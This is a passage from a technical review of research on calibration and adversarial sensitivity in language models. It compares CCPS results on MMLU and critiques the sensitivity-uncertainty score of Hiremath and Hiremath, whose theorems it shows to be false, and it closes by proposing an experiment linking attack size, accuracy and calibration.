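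3. Move the state in that direction in five equal steps and record the model's probabilities after each one.
4. Summarize the results, including the distance at which another token takes first place.
5. Feed the summary to a small separate network, trained on questions with known answers, that estimates the probability that the answer is right.

The table gives the average ECE on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in many subjects. LitCab trains an extra layer that adjusts the model's scores, and calibration tuning fine-tunes the model to judge its own answers.

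| Model | LitCab | Calibration tuning | CCPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.9% | 10.7% | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 45.6% | 12.1% | 6.3% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 13.5% | 8.2% | 5.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 43.2% | 45.2% | 6.3% |

Answers that took a larger disturbance to flip were more likely to be right, which sounds like the result for images. But the distance in CCPS is almost the same thing as the margin. In most language models, a single matrix multiplication turns the last internal state into scores. If $z_a$ and $z_b$ are the scores of the chosen token and its rival, and $w_a$ and $w_b$ are their rows in the matrix, the shortest distance to a tie is

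$$d = \frac{z_a - z_b}{\|w_a - w_b\|_2}$$

With a margin of 6 and a denominator of 2, the distance is 3. The denominator depends only on the two tokens, so with four answer letters it can take just six values, whatever the question. CCPS follows the steepest direction instead of the shortest, so its distances differ somewhat, but they still add little information to the scores. By contrast, an image's distance from the boundary also depends on how steeply the scores change around that image.

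CCPS is good evidence that a trained network can extract well-calibrated confidence from a model's last hidden state, but weak evidence that easily attacked texts are the ones on which the model is miscalibrated, because the method doesn't involve attacking texts.

### The sensitivity-uncertainty score

Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Sensitivity-Uncertainty Alignment in Large Language Models*, propose the most direct link between vulnerability and calibration. They argue that a model whose answers change under rewording should express doubt, and they score each input by how far it falls short:

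$$\text{SUA}(x) = S(x) - \lambda\,H(x)$$

Here $S(x)$ is the average difference between the model's answer probabilities for the original text and for altered versions, $H(x)$ is the entropy of the probabilities for the original, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the entropy. Suppose two questions both have $S(x) = 0.3$, but $H(x)$ is 0.05 for the first and 0.60 for the second. With $\lambda = 1$, their scores are 0.25 and −0.30. The first is more worrying because its answer is fragile even though the model gives it a very high probability.

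The idea is reasonable, but the theorem that is supposed to support it is false. It states that the risk of error under the worst allowed change is at most

$$R(x) + L\cdot\text{SUA}(x) + \kappa(x)$$

where $R(x)$ is the ordinary risk, $L$ converts differences in probability into risk, and $\kappa(x)$ is zero if the model's probabilities are the true ones. The proof starts from a bound that contains the largest difference over all altered versions, then replaces it with the average, which is never larger. If four rewordings change the probabilities by 0, 0, 0 and 0.6, the average is 0.15, and a limit that allows for a change of 0.15 does not cover the fourth. The proof also assumes that $\lambda H$ is at least as large as another entropy term, and later uses the inequality the wrong way round.

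Better algebra would not make the theorem true, because it fails in a simple case. If a model gives two answers their true probabilities, 0.7 and 0.3, and rewording never changes its output, its risk is 0.3 for every wording. The sensitivity is zero and the entropy is 0.61, so with $L = \lambda = 1$ the theorem's upper bound on the risk is 0.3 − 0.61 = −0.31, which is impossible because risk cannot be negative.

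According to a second theorem, high sensitivity combined with low entropy must raise the ECE. The proof derives this from the fact that a group's average risk is at least that same average minus a non-negative amount, which is true of every model and implies nothing about calibration. A model that is right on 99% of the test questions, with 99% confidence, would have an ECE close to zero on them, even if it reversed every answer when the questions were reworded.

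Hiremath and Hiremath also report results for a training method that uses the score. They name neither the models nor the datasets, so nothing shows that anyone ran the experiments, and the results are not evidence for the method. The score itself is still easy to test on a published model, by checking whether more sensitive answers are wrong more often than less sensitive answers given with equal confidence.

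### What has a counterpart in language models

| Finding for image classifiers | Closest result for language models | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Easily attacked inputs get less stable predictions | Sensitivity to random noise predicts disagreement between fine-tuned copies | Attacks, and larger models |
| Easily attacked inputs get more wrong answers | Attacks change wrong answers more often than right ones | A ranking by size of change |
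| Easily attacked inputs are generally worse calibrated | Stated confidence hardly falls when answers change | ECE for groups of inputs |
| Runs disagree about as often as they err | Fine-tuned copies disagree much less often | Copies that start from separate pretraining |

Only the first row comes close to a reproduction. The next two rows are analogues, and the image result in the last row does not carry over to language models.

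The missing experiment would not take much computing time. Hamman and colleagues fine-tuned 100 copies of a model on one dataset in under eight hours. A researcher could attack one copy, find the smallest number of words that must change to flip each answer, group the texts by that number, and compare accuracy, ECE and disagreement across the groups. Many texts would tie at one or two words, so the groups would be coarser than with images. The researcher would also need to repeat the attack at several temperatures, since extreme confidence can make text classifiers look robust when they are not.

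There is even less evidence on whether training can reduce the failures together. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) reports a method that lowered the calibration error of Mistral-7B from 0.335 to 0.149 and that of Llama-3.1 from 0.178 to 0.110, averaged over three seeds. The error varied more between runs for these two models than for two others, where it was nearly the same in every run. Since each model was already trained with several seeds, reporting how often the resulting copies agree, as *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) does, would take no extra training.
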